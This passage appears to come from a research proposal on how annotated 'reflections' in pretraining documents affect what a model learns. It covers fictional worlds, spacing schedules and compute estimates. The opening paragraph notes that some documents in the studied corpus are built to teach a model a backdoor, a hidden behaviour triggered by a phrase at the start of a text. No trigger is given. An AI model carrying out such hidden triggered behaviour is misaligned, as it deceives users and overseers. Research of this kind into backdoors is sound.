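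Some of these documents are designed to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase at the start of a text. Others describe fictional worlds with their own science. Within each kind, the share of documents with reflections varies from group to group.

*A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying* (2025) also uses documents about fictional events, to track how models memorize facts and exact sequences of words. The difference between the two matters for guidance as well, because a model might repeat a comment's wording without being able to use the judgment in it.

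Researchers could begin without training anything, because the finished models and saved copies from pretraining are public. They could ask these models to complete statements and to judge whether statements are true, as suggested earlier for testing corrections. The untreated model was trained on the same documents at the same steps, so its answers would show how easy each world is to learn without reflections.

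Comparing groups with different coverage would measure the effect of amount, because groups with higher coverage also have more reflections. Testing schedule would require new runs in which every world has the same number of annotated documents, such as 400, spaced 1, 10 or 100 steps apart. All the worlds could finish at step 43,000, since the longest schedule takes 40,000 steps.

One run could contain worlds with all three gaps, so random differences between runs would affect them all alike. Three runs, each giving every world a different gap than it had in the others, would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. The main risk is that what a model learned about one world would affect its answers about another.

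The planted documents suit this test because they are rare. Minder and colleagues also put one of five facts about the assistant's identity, such as its name, into about 10% of their reflections, and abandoned their planned evaluations of these facts too. But if the five facts are equally common, each appears about four times per step in the largest runs, so the model has no time to forget it between appearances.

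Facts about a fictional world would still test knowledge more than conduct. The new documents could instead describe worlds with their own customs, such as a seller's duty to tell the buyer who the previous owner was, and the characters could be judged by those customs in the reflections. In the test, the model would choose what a seller in that world should do.
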